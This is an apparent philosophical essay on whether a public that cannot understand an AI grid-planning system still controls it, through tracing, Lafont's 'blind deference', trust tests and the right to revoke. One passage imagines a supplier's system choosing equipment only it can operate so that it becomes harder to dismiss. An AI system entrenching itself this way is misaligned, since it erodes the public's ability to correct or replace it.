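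A critic could reply that a post office clerk, who counts as part of the state on this view, has no more say over foreign policy than a voter does. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose to work for the state, while most citizens had no choice about belonging to it. That difference matters more to blame than to control, since a sailor forced into the navy still controls the ship while he is steering it.

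If Lawford-Smith is right, the engineer's advice could give the assembly control of the grid without giving the public control of anything. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Responsibility for States' Actions*, describe two ways to think about what voters do when they elect officials. Voters might hand over every decision for a few years. Or they might still be making decisions through the officials, because officials have to answer to citizens through parties, petitions, protests and the next election. On the second account, the engineer could understand the plans on the public's behalf, but only if voters could tell when the officials who listened to her had let them down.

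### What the drunk driver chose

Philosophers applied tracing to people before anyone applied it to machines. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for hitting a pedestrian because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

Suppose that in 2030 a public knowingly votes to let an AI system plan its power grid and to close the office whose engineers could check the plans. By 2045, nobody can tell what a plan will do. The public may well be responsible for the blackouts that follow, but it no longer controls the system.

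Some earlier choices do give people control over later events. A woman who sets an alarm for seven controls when she wakes up, even though she is asleep at the time, because she chose the hour and had good reason to expect the alarm to ring. Likewise, if the voters of 2030 chose a well-tested system in order to keep the lights on, and it does, they have some control over the lights being on in 2045. The drunk driver's choice to drink was different, because he didn't drink in order to hit anyone.

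This kind of control is limited to what the public wanted when it handed over the decisions. A woman who changes her mind at midnight can reset her alarm. If voters in 2045 care more about the countryside than voters did in 2030, they need a way to make the system respond that the earlier vote doesn't give them.

The voters of 2045 also include people who were children in 2030 and people who voted against the change. If an assembly is a group agent, it can remain responsible for a decision after every member who made it has left, as a company remains liable for an old contract. But a newly elected member did nothing in 2030 that could make her responsible for that decision. She can be to blame only for what she has done or failed to do since.

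### What could the public have foreseen?

The philosopher Manuel Vargas thinks tracing explains much less than most of his colleagues believe. He argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time. Timpe describes two of Vargas's cases in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*.

Jeff is a middle manager who has to tell long-serving employees they are losing their jobs, and he does it rudely and cruelly. He has been a jerk since fifteen, when he noticed that jerks seemed to do well with girls and set out to become one. It worked. He chose this freely, but no fifteen-year-old in his position could have foreseen that it would one day make him mistreat people he was laying off.

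Paulina takes her two-year-old son for a picnic in Florida. An alligator attacks the boy, and she is too frightened to move. She had known since childhood that she was afraid of such animals, and she could have had therapy. But when she last thought about it, she had no plans to have children and no reason to expect that her fear would ever lead to someone's death.

Vargas argues that in both cases we feel the person is responsible, but we can't find an earlier moment when they acted freely and could have foreseen the result. A public could be in Jeff's position. Suppose an assembly lets an AI system schedule repairs to power lines. The system does this well, so later assemblies give it more to do, and thirty years later it decides who loses power in a shortage. The members who first let it schedule repairs could hardly have foreseen that.

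Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Vargas asks for too much detail. Jeff couldn't have foreseen that he would fire those people on that day in that way. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and this is enough. They trace Paulina's responsibility, if she has any, to a different moment, when she negligently took a small child to Florida without finding out about the wildlife.

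This is convincing about Jeff, but a very general description can set too low a standard, as with John and the treadmill. Control depends on whether the public could have foreseen that it would lose the ability to judge the plans. An assembly that approves some repair schedules probably can't foresee this, but a public that closes the only office that can check the plans can do so quite easily, even if it has no idea which blackouts will follow.

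Timpe adds that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before someone ought to consider it. Alvin juggles borrowed watches, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha ought to think much harder about the consequences. Suppose that closing the engineers' office would save $5 million but carry a 2 percent chance of causing a $2 billion blackout. The expected loss is $40 million, eight times the saving, so members could not excuse themselves by saying that a blackout was unlikely.

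Timpe also argues that ignorance is no excuse if a person would have done the same thing anyway. He adapts a case from Thomas Aquinas in which Tamler, who wants to murder his enemy Dan, is practising archery when he shoots at what he takes to be a deer in the bushes and kills Dan. Timpe blames Tamler because he would have shot even if he had known it was Dan. But Tamler did not control whether Dan died. He got what he wanted by accident, as an assembly does when it wants cheaper electricity and happens to approve the right plan.

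### Losing understanding a little at a time

A public is more likely to lose its understanding of the grid over several votes than in one, because each decision that reduces its understanding can lead to another. Suppose an assembly cuts the trial period for new plans and later votes to abolish its inspectorate. By the second vote, the members may no longer know what an inspector could have told them.

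The philosopher Carl Ginet allows blame to pass down such a chain under strict conditions. Whoever took the first step must have known that it would or might lead to the next one. At every later step, they must either have known where it might lead or been to blame for not knowing. So if the members who cut the trial period honestly and reasonably thought that the cut made no difference, the first condition fails, and on Ginet's account blame does not pass down the chain.

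Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Levy draw a more radical conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it comes from an earlier blameworthy act. If that act was also done in ignorance, we have to look further back, until we find an act that the person believed at the time to be wrong, all things considered. Such acts are rare, so on this view most people who do wrong in ignorance are blameless. An assembly that drifted into ignorance over thirty years would almost certainly be blameless too.

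William FitzPatrick replies that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes that his methods are acceptable. On this view, an assembly that abolished its inspectors without ever asking what they did would be to blame for its resulting ignorance. Levy objects that Mr. Potter doesn't see his faults as faults, and so has no reason of his own to correct them.

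This dispute affects whom we should blame for the loss of control, but not whether control has been lost. Whether the assembly is blameless or lazy, it can't tell what the next plan will do. Unlike a drunk driver, who will be sober by morning, an assembly that has lost its engineers has to train new ones, and it needs someone who still understands the grid well enough to teach them.

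## The view that well-founded trust preserves control

An assembly that employs an engineer to read its grid plans still has to decide whether to rely on her. Its members can't check her work, but they may know whom she answers to, what she has recommended before and what she thinks a power grid is for. On the fourth view, such knowledge can be enough for control if it gives the members good reason to expect the engineer, or the AI system itself, to decide as they would if they understood the plans.

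The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that citizens don't govern themselves if their political system expects them to defer blindly to other people's decisions. Some of her critics seemed to take "blind" to mean "uninformed", which would count against almost every voter. Lafont replied in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) by separating three things the word could mean, and the view that well-founded trust preserves control rests on this distinction.

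### Three kinds of blind deference

Deference is politically blind if the person who defers has no reason to expect the agent to decide as she would if she had considered the question with the relevant information. Lafont's example is a voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin, so that for all she knows, her representative will oppose everything she wants.

A person's deference is reflectively blind if she has no reason to choose the agent she defers to. The assembly's deference would be blind in this way if it bought its planning system from whichever supplier came first in the alphabet. Lafont holds that such deference rules out control. But having a reason is not enough to establish control, because the reason may have nothing to do with what the members want. They might have bought the system that won the most engineering prizes and still have no idea how it would weigh an unspoilt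 valley against lower bills. Their deference would then be politically blind, though not reflectively blind.

Deference is informationally blind if the person deferring knows nothing about the issue. Lafont's key claim is that people can defer in this way and still keep control, as long as their deference is not politically blind as well. Even if no member of the assembly can tell a substation from a power station, careful tests might show that the system ranks the country's aims as the members do. They could then expect it to write the plans they would have chosen, and approve those plans without learning any engineering.

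Any reason to expect agreement, however weak, keeps deference from being politically blind. Lafont (2020), in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts*, presents the absence of blind deference as only a minimal condition of self-government, and meeting it may not give people much control. If the members with two buttons had a tip that was right 51 percent of the time, they would not be blind, but they would do barely better than by tossing a coin. Lafont also thinks it does not help that people deferred freely and can take their authority back, though Jane Mansbridge disagrees.

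People can also trust for good reasons and still be wrong. Lafont writes that "being wrong is not the same as being blind", and a swindler's client who had studied the forged accounts would not be blind, but he would not control what happened to his money. Trust preserves control only if the members have strong reasons to expect the system to agree with them and it in fact does.

A decision can be correct without being one that the members would have made. The political philosopher Robert Goodin asked Lafont about two citizens who defer to majority votes. One has read a proof by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule produces the outcome she wants more often than any other rule, and Lafont accepts that this citizen is not politically blind. The other defers because she thinks majorities are most likely to be right. Lafont considers her politically blind,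 because the right decision might go against everything she values.

Lafont answers that even someone who values correct decisions above all else cannot make a decision her own just by learning that it is correct. It might be right to allow gene editing in human embryos because it is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh serious risks, and each reason commits a person to different views on other questions. This is a good answer for decisions that depend on values, but it is harder to apply to technical ones, because members who know nothing about engineering may not know the reasons for a plan even if the system shares all their values. If making a decision one's own always required knowing the reasons, informational blindness would rule out control after all.

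### Aims for citizens, means for experts

An AI system can share the members' aims only if the members have some. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims and leave experts to find the means. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković 2015) explains that Christiano thinks law and economics are too complex for most citizens because they have their own jobs to do, not because they lack talent. Citizens remain in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims, including how to trade one off against another. They do this mostly by choosing among packages of aims that parties and civic groups put together. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *values only voting* (2017) contrasts this proposal, which limits what people vote on, with Ilya Somin's proposal that governments do less so that voters need to know less.

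Voters might decide, for example, how much they would pay to prevent an hour of blackouts, and the AI system would work out where to put the power lines. But the choice of means often determines what the aims amount to in practice. Suppose a country has ten million households, and the assembly resolves that the average household should lose power for no more than six minutes a year. One plan would cut off a million households for an hour each. Another would cut off ten thousand households in a single valley for a hundred hours each. Both meet the target, so in choosing between them the AI system would also decide whether a million households share the burden or one valley bears all of it. The members could add a rule that no household may lose power for more than ten hours, but only if they foresaw the problem.

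Lafont's *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* keeps Christiano's division of labour but limits it. In her view, equal rights restrict which aims and means are acceptable, and aren't just another aim to balance against prosperity or low inflation. An efficient means can violate someone's rights, so citizens can't leave the means entirely to experts.

Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, adds that voters choose politicians for their values, while experts get their positions only for their knowledge. In the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors and economists could explain the trade-offs if medical resources ran short, but they had no special right to decide between them. An assembly that buys a planning system for its skill likewise has not checked whether the system's priorities match those of the assembly's members.

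Herzog, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, replies that some disputes are about means. Scientists may propose different ways to limit climate change, and judging between them may take detailed knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. Citizens then have to work out who the real experts are, while companies pay for opinions that create doubt. Lafont suggests that political parties can help, because they have the staff and the incentive to turn expert knowledge into programmes that voters can compare. She concedes that parties are in crisis and that it is unclear whether they can still do this.

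People's stated aims may also depend on the wording of the question. Ivanković discusses framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions of a choice lead people to choose differently. A plan may get more votes when it is described as keeping the lights on in 99 percent of homes than when it is described as leaving 1 percent without power. An AI system that described the options could therefore influence the aims it was supposed to serve.

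### Can a citizens' panel decide for everyone?

Citizens could also defer to people like themselves. A citizens' panel, or deliberative minipublic, is a group chosen largely by lot that hears from experts, discusses an issue and makes a recommendation. A hundred people could spend a year learning about the grid, and everyone else could then follow their advice. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren recommend this for citizens who lack the time or interest to form their own opinion.

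Lafont objects that unless the panel is unanimous, a citizen has no more reason to think she shares the majority's values than the minority's, so if she follows the majority, she defers blindly. Votes like hers could also raise support for a proposal from 65 to 80 percent, making it look far more popular than it is.

André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg defend what they call "semi-blind" deference. They think people can simply follow a panel that confirms what they already tended to believe, but should look into its arguments if they are undecided, if the panel contradicts them, or if it splits narrowly, such as 52 to 48. Lafont finds this sensible but says nobody in these cases is deferring blindly, because they either follow their own opinion or study the arguments. The disputed case is someone who has no opinion and follows the panel without studying its arguments.

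Lafont's objection seems too strong when applied to someone who has no idea where she stands. If 70 out of 100 randomly chosen people favoured a plan after a year of study, there is roughly a 70 percent chance that she would have favoured it too. Majorities contain more people than minorities, which is also why the first of Goodin's citizens can expect to get her way more often under majority rule, and Lafont accepts that citizen's reason. With a panel of 100, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a 70 percent result suggests that most of the public would favour the plan after the same study, while a 52 percent result could easily be chance.

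Lafont also points out that panel members often change their minds drastically, so there is no particular reason to expect their decisions to match what the public wants. But by her own definition, what matters is how citizens would decide if they were informed, and what panel members decide once they are informed is good evidence of that.

The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the panel resembles the public. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that typically only 8 to 13 percent of the people invited agree to take part, and people with free weekends may have unusual views. A farmer who knows that panels usually side with the cities also has a specific reason to expect to disagree with the panel. Partly sighted deference therefore seems possible for citizens without strong views, but not for members of a lasting minority.

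Lafont still worries that panel members answer to nobody. Most of the evidence that they behave responsibly comes from panels that only gave advice, and she expects their behavior to change if they get real power. She would have panels inform public debate instead of deciding for the public.

### Reasons to trust an AI system

An AI system's record is one possible reason to trust it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a system more reliable than they are. Suppose people would pick the better of two plans 60 percent of the time and the system would pick it 90 percent of the time. If they overrule the system whenever they disagree with it, they will still pick the better plan only 60 percent of the time.

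Lange nevertheless rejects this view. Users of a successful but opaque system may assume that it has already taken account of everything they know, and it shows none of the hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. He thinks they should defer by default but reconsider in four situations. The first is when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, as when a system tested in mild winters plans for a very cold one. The second is when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, such as plans that keep favouring one region. The third is when an equally reliable human or AI adviser disagrees. The fourth is when the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider, as when a member has just heard that the steelworks in her district is closing.

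Suppose one plan in ten raises a warning like this, and the system is right about only 30 percent of those plans. If the members overrule it only in those cases, they will pick the better plan 94 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. They can do this without reading a plan, but someone has to keep the record and notice the warnings. Lange argues that few current systems meet his requirements, though some for medical imaging come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. Greater ability won't be enough by itself, because many of his requirements concern how people check a system.

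His question, however, is when to accept a system's answers as true. A record of accurate forecasts gives the members reason to believe the system about next winter's demand for electricity, but they can't learn from it whether the system would share out a shortage as they would. They need a record of its choices in cases where their aims conflicted to judge that.

Shared interests can also justify trust. A minister who lives in the valley would lose power in a blackout along with her neighbours, so she has her own reason to prevent one. An AI system has no home that would lose power, so this basis for trust applies mainly to the people behind it. If the supplier pays a penalty for every hour of blackout, the members have reason to expect it to prevent blackouts, but not to protect the view from the valley. In the economists' model, the penalty raises the congruence parameter only for preventing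 blackouts.

Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a language model can answer for its choices as an official can. It can produce plausible reasons for whatever people ask about, so they are a poor guide to what it will do next. Revel and Pénigaud also stress that people need to understand the rules by which someone gains power over them. This is compatible with Lafont's view, because a citizen who knows nothing about substations can still know who decides and how.

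The members could also consult rival AI advisers, even if they understood none of them. If two advisers each approve a harmful plan 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will approve it only 1 percent of the time. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, consulting the second provides no extra protection. When the two disagree, the members know to wait, but they don't know which adviser is right.

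AI systems might help a public work out its aims. Revel and Pénigaud study tools that collect many people's opinions and summarise what they have in common. These tools are still hard to use on a large scale. Researchers tested one of them, the Habermas Machine, on groups of about five people.

Even a perfect summary could not always identify what the public wants, because the answer can depend on how preferences are counted. Suppose four voters out of seven rank cheap electricity first, reliable second and clean third. Two rank reliable first, then clean, then cheap, and one ranks clean first, then reliable, then cheap. If only first choices count, cheap wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, reliable beats cheap by nine points to eight. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want people to treat such summaries as a guide, not as binding decisions.

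They also warn that if people came to regard a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement, and deference would become unconditional and blind. That deference would not have to be blind in Lafont's sense, since people could have strong evidence that the system shared their aims even if they could never second-guess it. But they might not notice if it stopped sharing those aims.

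### The regress of trust

Suppose an independent tester certifies that the grid system shares the assembly's aims. If the members can't judge the system, they may not be able to judge the tester either. They could ask a university to vouch for the tester, but then they need a reason to rely on the university. This chain could go on forever, or it could run in a circle, as when a supplier vouches for a tester it pays. The members have a reason of their own to trust the system only if the chain ends in something they can judge for themselves.

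Long chains also weaken the evidence. If the original verdict is right, and each link has a 90 percent chance of passing on the verdict it receives and otherwise passes on the opposite, the members will receive the right verdict 82 percent of the time after two links but only about 55 percent of the time after ten. They would never be quite blind in Lafont's sense, but with enough links they would do little better than by tossing a coin.

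Christiano's account offers one way to stop the regress. Ivanković describes how an economist can explain much of what she knows to a policy analyst. The analyst can explain enough of that to a politician or a journalist, who can explain it to ordinary citizens. Each person understands part of what the previous one knows, and so can ask questions and notice evasions. In the same way, an engineer could explain a grid plan to an energy official, who could explain it to the assembly. But if no engineer can follow the plan, none can explain it to the official. An explanation from the AI system could replace the engineer's only if someone could tell whether it was true or merely plausible.

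People can also stop the regress by looking at results, since they can see without an expert's help that the lights are out. Christiano gives citizens an indirect role in judging whether policy pursues their aims, but Ivanković finds it unclear what this involves. Agencies might measure progress and report to the public, or citizens might judge by outcomes alone. Citizens would have to trust the agencies' reports, and outcomes are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a well-run grid has a 2 percent chance of a national blackout each year. It then has about a 67 percent chance of going twenty years without one. If the AI system doubled the yearly risk, that chance would still be about 44 percent, so twenty years without a blackout would give the members very little evidence about whether the system had doubled the risk.

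The members can sometimes test the inspector without understanding her work. They could hire a rival firm to put serious faults into ten of a hundred old plans and seal a list of the ones it had changed. Someone who picked ten plans at random would find one of the changed plans on average. If the inspector found nine, any member could confirm it by comparing her list with the firm's. The members would still have to make sure that the firm didn't leak its list, but politicians know how to investigate leaks. A more serious limit is that the test covers only faults the firm can think of, and an AI system might make mistakes that nobody has imagined.

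Whether the assembly in the original example has control therefore depends on what its members know about the system's aims. If they have only the supplier's assurances, which the supplier would give even if they were false, they defer blindly and are not in control. They can control ordinary bills and blackouts without understanding the plans if they have a tester who has passed sealed trials and a record of plans that followed their priorities when those priorities conflicted. They would have much weaker grounds for thinking they controlled the risk of a rare disaster.

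## The view that the right to decide and revoke is enough

On the fifth view, the assembly controls its planning system if it can get rid of the system, even without good grounds for trusting it. A householder who knows nothing about plumbing is still in charge of her house as long as she can send the plumber away.

Some defenders of this view say that a public that authorises decisions, and can withdraw that authorisation, is in control regardless of what it understands. Others say that nobody owes the public control over outcomes, and that citizens have no complaint if each has an equal say in a fair procedure.

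### Elections as a way to remove rulers

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. He concluded that the people in a democracy don't rule and can only accept or refuse the politicians who compete to rule them (Ingham 2016, *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*).

The political scientist William Riker reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of voting. He argued that elections don't reveal a popular will that officials could carry out, because majority preferences can be circular, as they were with cheap, reliable and clean electricity. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes him calling the contrary view "empty". Riker thought elections were useful only because they let voters remove officials.

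In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski defends elections even assuming they give voters no control over policy. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The government has no reason to please anyone, since nothing it does will affect the next toss. But the losers may still prefer to wait for the next toss rather than fight.

Suppose two parties divide 100 units of benefits each term, with 70 for the winner and 30 for the loser, and value each term at 90 percent of the one before. If a fair coin decides who wins each later term, the loser expects 30 now and 50 in each of those terms, which is worth 480. A civil war would give each side an even chance of taking everything for good, worth 500 on average, but each would lose 100 in the fighting, leaving 400. The loser therefore does better by waiting. If the other side stayed in office permanently,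 the loser could expect only 300 and would do better to fight.

This is a good argument for being able to change governments peacefully, but it doesn't show that voters control what governments do. Schumpeter denied that they did. Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. The assembly could be democratic in this sense and still have no more influence over blackouts than a coin toss would.

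### The autocrat and his central banker

Ingham argues that Schumpeter conceded too much. Ingham imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will. The autocrat knows nothing about monetary policy and has no opinion on interest rates. But if he wanted a policy, he would tell the banker, who would adopt it to keep his job. Ingham concludes that the autocrat controls monetary policy even while he ignores it, and that the people likewise control policy in an area if any policy they collectively wanted there would be enacted.

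This is the best argument that an ignorant public can be in control, and it fits the assembly quite well. The members can't read a grid plan, but they might decide they want no pylons in a certain valley. If the supplier would then have the system write a plan without them for fear of losing the contract, the members control whether the valley gets pylons.

Members still have to be capable of wanting something. Ingham accepts that an autocrat in a coma controls nothing, even if his officials would obey him once he woke up. Members can want a valley without pylons, but they can hardly prefer one setting of a thousand switches to another if they have no idea what the switches do.

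Controlling a policy is also different from controlling its results. Ingham describes an investor who knows nothing about finance and lets a self-serving adviser talk him into bad investments. The investor controls his portfolio, since nobody can buy or sell without him, but he doesn't control when he can retire. Likewise, the assembly controls which plan becomes law but not how high next winter's bills will be.

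An adviser who could make the autocrat want *any* policy would control policy through him. Ingham doubts that politicians have this power over voters, because rival parties can gain by opposing an unpopular policy, and because supporters start to distrust their party's advice when it backs something out of character. An assembly that gets all its information about the grid from one AI system lacks both protections.

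### Mansbridge and the dictator

On Lafont's reading, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge holds a very simple version of this view, that citizens don't defer blindly as long as they have authorised an agent to decide and can revoke the authorisation. Lafont replies that this is like saying that people who let a dictator make all their political decisions live in a democracy, so long as they can change their minds later. Choosing the dictator freely gives them no reason to expect decisions they could accept as their own.

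Mansbridge asks for more than the right to decide and revoke. In *A Citizen-Centered Theory* (2020), she says that people have learned that they often achieve their goals better by limiting their own power, as when they put courts, central banks and other bodies beyond their immediate control. She says they must still be able to revoke those bodies' powers, "even with self-imposed difficulty", but she also wants citizens to be able to monitor the bodies and contest what they do. In her view, a body's legitimacy depends on how much deference it needs, how well people can justify that deference, how democratically they set the body up, and what controls remain. She thinks no institution is ever fully legitimate.

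The dictator comparison is therefore unfair to Mansbridge, but it does count against anyone who thinks the bare right to revoke is enough. The comparison is stronger when that right is harder for the people to use. The British House of Commons can bring down a prime minister in an evening, so few people would call a prime minister a dictator. A ruler whom the people can dismiss only after ten years is much more like one.

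Przeworski explains that the delay matters because no contract with a dictator can cover every situation. The dictator decides whatever the contract leaves out, and he can use those decisions to weaken his opponents until he can ignore the contract. A supplier could do something similar to the assembly without breaking any promise. If its planning system kept choosing equipment that only that system could operate, each plan would make the supplier harder to dismiss.

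Mansbridge also notes in passing an important difference between citizens authorising a body themselves and earlier citizens having done it for them. A member elected this year never agreed to the planning system. Her colleagues can say that she has accepted it by not moving to repeal it, but only if she could realistically get it repealed.

### An equal say

Other philosophers think democracy is mainly about how citizens stand towards one another. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting as a way to settle deep disagreements about justice, because it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. Niko Kolodny argues that a citizen has too little influence in a large democracy for the value of her vote to lie in getting her what she wants. He thinks democracy matters because giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions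 keeps some people from ranking above others.

Neither argument depends on whether voters understand the results. If all members of the assembly are equally ignorant of what a plan will do and each has one vote, none ranks above the others. Lafont objects that institutions can treat citizens as equals and still give them no control. A defender of equal standing can agree, because the defender claims that citizens are owed equality, which is different from control over the grid.

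However, equality among the members doesn't make them equal to the people who run the planning system. If the supplier's engineers can adjust which regions the system favours, a few dozen people have far more influence over the grid than anyone else in the country. By Kolodny's standard, this is what democracy should prevent. A coin toss would be less objectionable, since a coin isn't anyone's superior. An AI system that nobody could adjust might be less objectionable too, though citizens would have even less control over it.

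### Voting on how an AI system is built

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the procedural approach to AI systems in detail, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Developers usually make the important choices about an AI system themselves, but they identify eight stages at which everyone affected could have a say. These range from deciding whether to build the system for a given use, through choosing its training data and objectives, to deciding how it behaves once it is in service.

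Their model of the finished system treats it as a black box, *f*, which takes a task *X* and the stated preferences *P* of *n* groups and produces an output *Y*:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*.

In the grid example, *X* might be the demand forecast for next winter, *P*₁ the preferences of rural households, and *Y* a plan for the grid. If no change in anyone's preferences would ever change the plan, the system ignores the public completely. Bachmann and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of dictatorship.

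They then judge the system by standards that social choice theorists apply to voting rules. One is that nobody should end up worse off for having stated a preference. Another is that the system should not choose an output if everyone prefers another available one. AI systems are too complicated for anyone to guarantee that they meet these standards, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations. A tester could run the grid system on a thousand cases, with and without the wishes of rural households, and count how often including those wishes made the households worse off.

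The rule for combining preferences can greatly affect the result. Suppose five groups must agree on how many hours of blackout a year they would tolerate before refusing to use the system, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 6 and 40. The average is 10.4 hours and the median is 3. If the last group exaggerates and says 400, the average rises to 82.4 but the median stays at 3. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based methods for setting such thresholds because they limit the effect of extreme or strategic answers.

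The model requires very little knowledge from voters. A group can take part without knowing how the system works, as long as it provides a statement, perhaps as simple as "Protect hospitals first", from which someone can work out which of two outputs it would prefer. In practice, another AI model might work out the preference. For technical choices such as the system's architecture, people could vote on properties they care about, such as how much energy it uses. Bachmann and colleagues expect that many people would need time to deliberate with expert advice, or organisations with technical expertise to represent them. They add that good methods for consulting non-experts on technically complex decisions don't exist yet.

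This low requirement causes trouble in the assembly's case because the preferences in the model are between *outputs*, and the output here is a plan. Rural households who want fewer blackouts are in the same position as the members with two buttons. Whoever translates their wish into a preference between plans has to predict the effects on their behalf, and the households can't check the prediction. The tester who counts how often the households end up worse off has the same problem.

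Bachmann and colleagues also exclude the developer from the group whose preferences count, because the developer ultimately decides what *f* will be. They leave the monitoring of systems already in use to wider governance. So their proposal would give the public a say in what it authorises, but they don't explain how the public would know when to withdraw that authorisation.

### The King's right to refuse

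In Britain, a bill becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who blocked a bill about the Scottish militia in 1708. King Charles has the same legal right, but if he used it against the wishes of his ministers and Parliament, he would cause a constitutional crisis and almost certainly lose. A legal right to refuse can therefore last for centuries after its holder can no longer use it effectively, and the same might happen to the assembly's right.

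Defenders of the procedural view can reply that an unused power can still be effective. Like the King, Pettit's cowboy and the autocrat with the central bank do not intervene, but unlike him, they would get their way if they did.

If the assembly approved every plan for thirty years, its voting record therefore wouldn't show whether it could still refuse one. The members could test this, for example by running the grid on an old plan for one week each year. They would know they could still refuse if the supplier, the ministry and the power stations all complied and the electricity stayed on.

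Powers of removal seem to last better when people use them. Przeworski reports that democracies have been most stable when the head of government changed once every two to five years, and more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature. Stability may also cause some of the turnover, since politicians in a secure democracy have less to fear from leaving office.

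### When to revoke, and at what price

Even when members can still repeal the plans, that power is useless if they can't tell when they need it, and of little use if repeal would hurt more than the plans do. These two problems make each other worse.

Suppose that replacing the planning system would cost the country $30 billion, and that the assembly values each year at 90 percent of the year before. Removing a fault that costs $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion, which is less than the cost of replacement, so the members should put up with it. They should replace the system only if it does more than $3 billion of harm a year. If they let the last human planners retire and the cost of replacement rises to $100 billion, they should tolerate up to $10 billion of harm a year.

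These figures assume that the members know the system is to blame. If they think there is only a 50% chance that it is, they should tolerate twice as much harm, or $20 billion a year in the second case. A supplier that understood this could serve its own interests up to that limit without much risk of dismissal. The right to revoke limits how much the system can harm the public, but the limit is higher when the public knows less about the system or depends on it more.

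Mansbridge's phrase "self-imposed difficulty" suggests the reply that a decision being hard to reverse doesn't by itself mean the people have lost control. Countries make their constitutions hard to amend on purpose. This reply works when the people chose the difficulty and know how to overcome it, but not when an assembly became dependent on a system one contract at a time.

The assembly can also make it easier to revoke the system's authority. It could pay a second supplier to keep a rival system ready, employ enough engineers to run the grid by hand for a year, or make the system's authority lapse every five years unless the members renew it. With an expiry date, repeal would no longer depend on someone noticing a problem. But the members would still need some basis for deciding whether to renew, and if they always renewed without one, they would be rubber-stamping the system instead of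 its plans. Whether voters dismiss governments for good reasons is a separate, empirical question.

### Decisions that people can follow

A more fundamental objection is that a public needs to understand the reasoning behind the decisions that bind it, even if it can revoke them. The philosopher John Danaher makes this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He starts from David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise, which is that knowing better than others doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher argues that good results don't make a public decision legitimate if the people it coerces can't understand or take part in the reasoning that produced it. On this view, a grid system's decisions could be illegitimate even if they cut blackouts by half.

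Danaher's test is demanding, since few citizens could follow the reasoning behind their country's pension formula. He can reply that an expert could at least explain it to them.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) offers a compromise. He agrees that the opacity of AI systems undermines their legitimacy, and proposes that citizens draft a constitution for AI and that every leading model in their country be trained on it. Citizens could then read and debate the principles behind the system. He admits that training on written principles does little to explain particular decisions, so a voter in the valley could learn that the system gives priority to hospitals but not why it cut off her street.

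The political philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that those who use computer systems to govern must be able to explain how they do it. They owe the explanation mainly to the political community, because it authorises their power, and secondarily to the person affected by a particular decision.

Lazar argues that authorising someone to govern is like consenting, because it makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong. If a patient agrees to an operation without knowing what it is, her consent may not count, and the same goes for a public that authorises power it can't see. Consent can also be withdrawn, so people need to know whether it still holds. Lazar imagines a town that picks a hundred litter constables at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the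 passer-by can't tell the constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

This bears directly on the procedural view, because it implies that the right to revoke itself requires some knowledge. Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out whether the people in power have a right to it and are using it properly, not that every citizen understand every decision. An explanation of the whole system may be enough for this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists what Lazar thinks such an explanation has to show, including that the training data were suitable evidence and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

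The supplier could show the assembly that its system had learned from cold winters as well as mild ones, but it would be much harder to show that the system had the right reasons for a plan nobody can explain. A defender of the procedural view can accept Lazar's requirement and say that explanation is part of a fair procedure, but then she can no longer say that a public is in control regardless of what it understands.

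### The assembly with and without repeal

Suppose the assembly could replace the planning system within a year at a price the country could afford, and could reject a plan and still have a working one in force. Suppose also that its members had tried both. They would then control whether an AI system plans the grid at all, and they could get rid of any plan whose effects were bad enough for them to notice and trace back to it. Mansbridge would want them to monitor the system as well, and Lazar would want the supplier to explain it. Even without monitoring or explanations, the members would have some real authority. But they still couldn't deliberately lower bills by choosing between two plans they don't understand.

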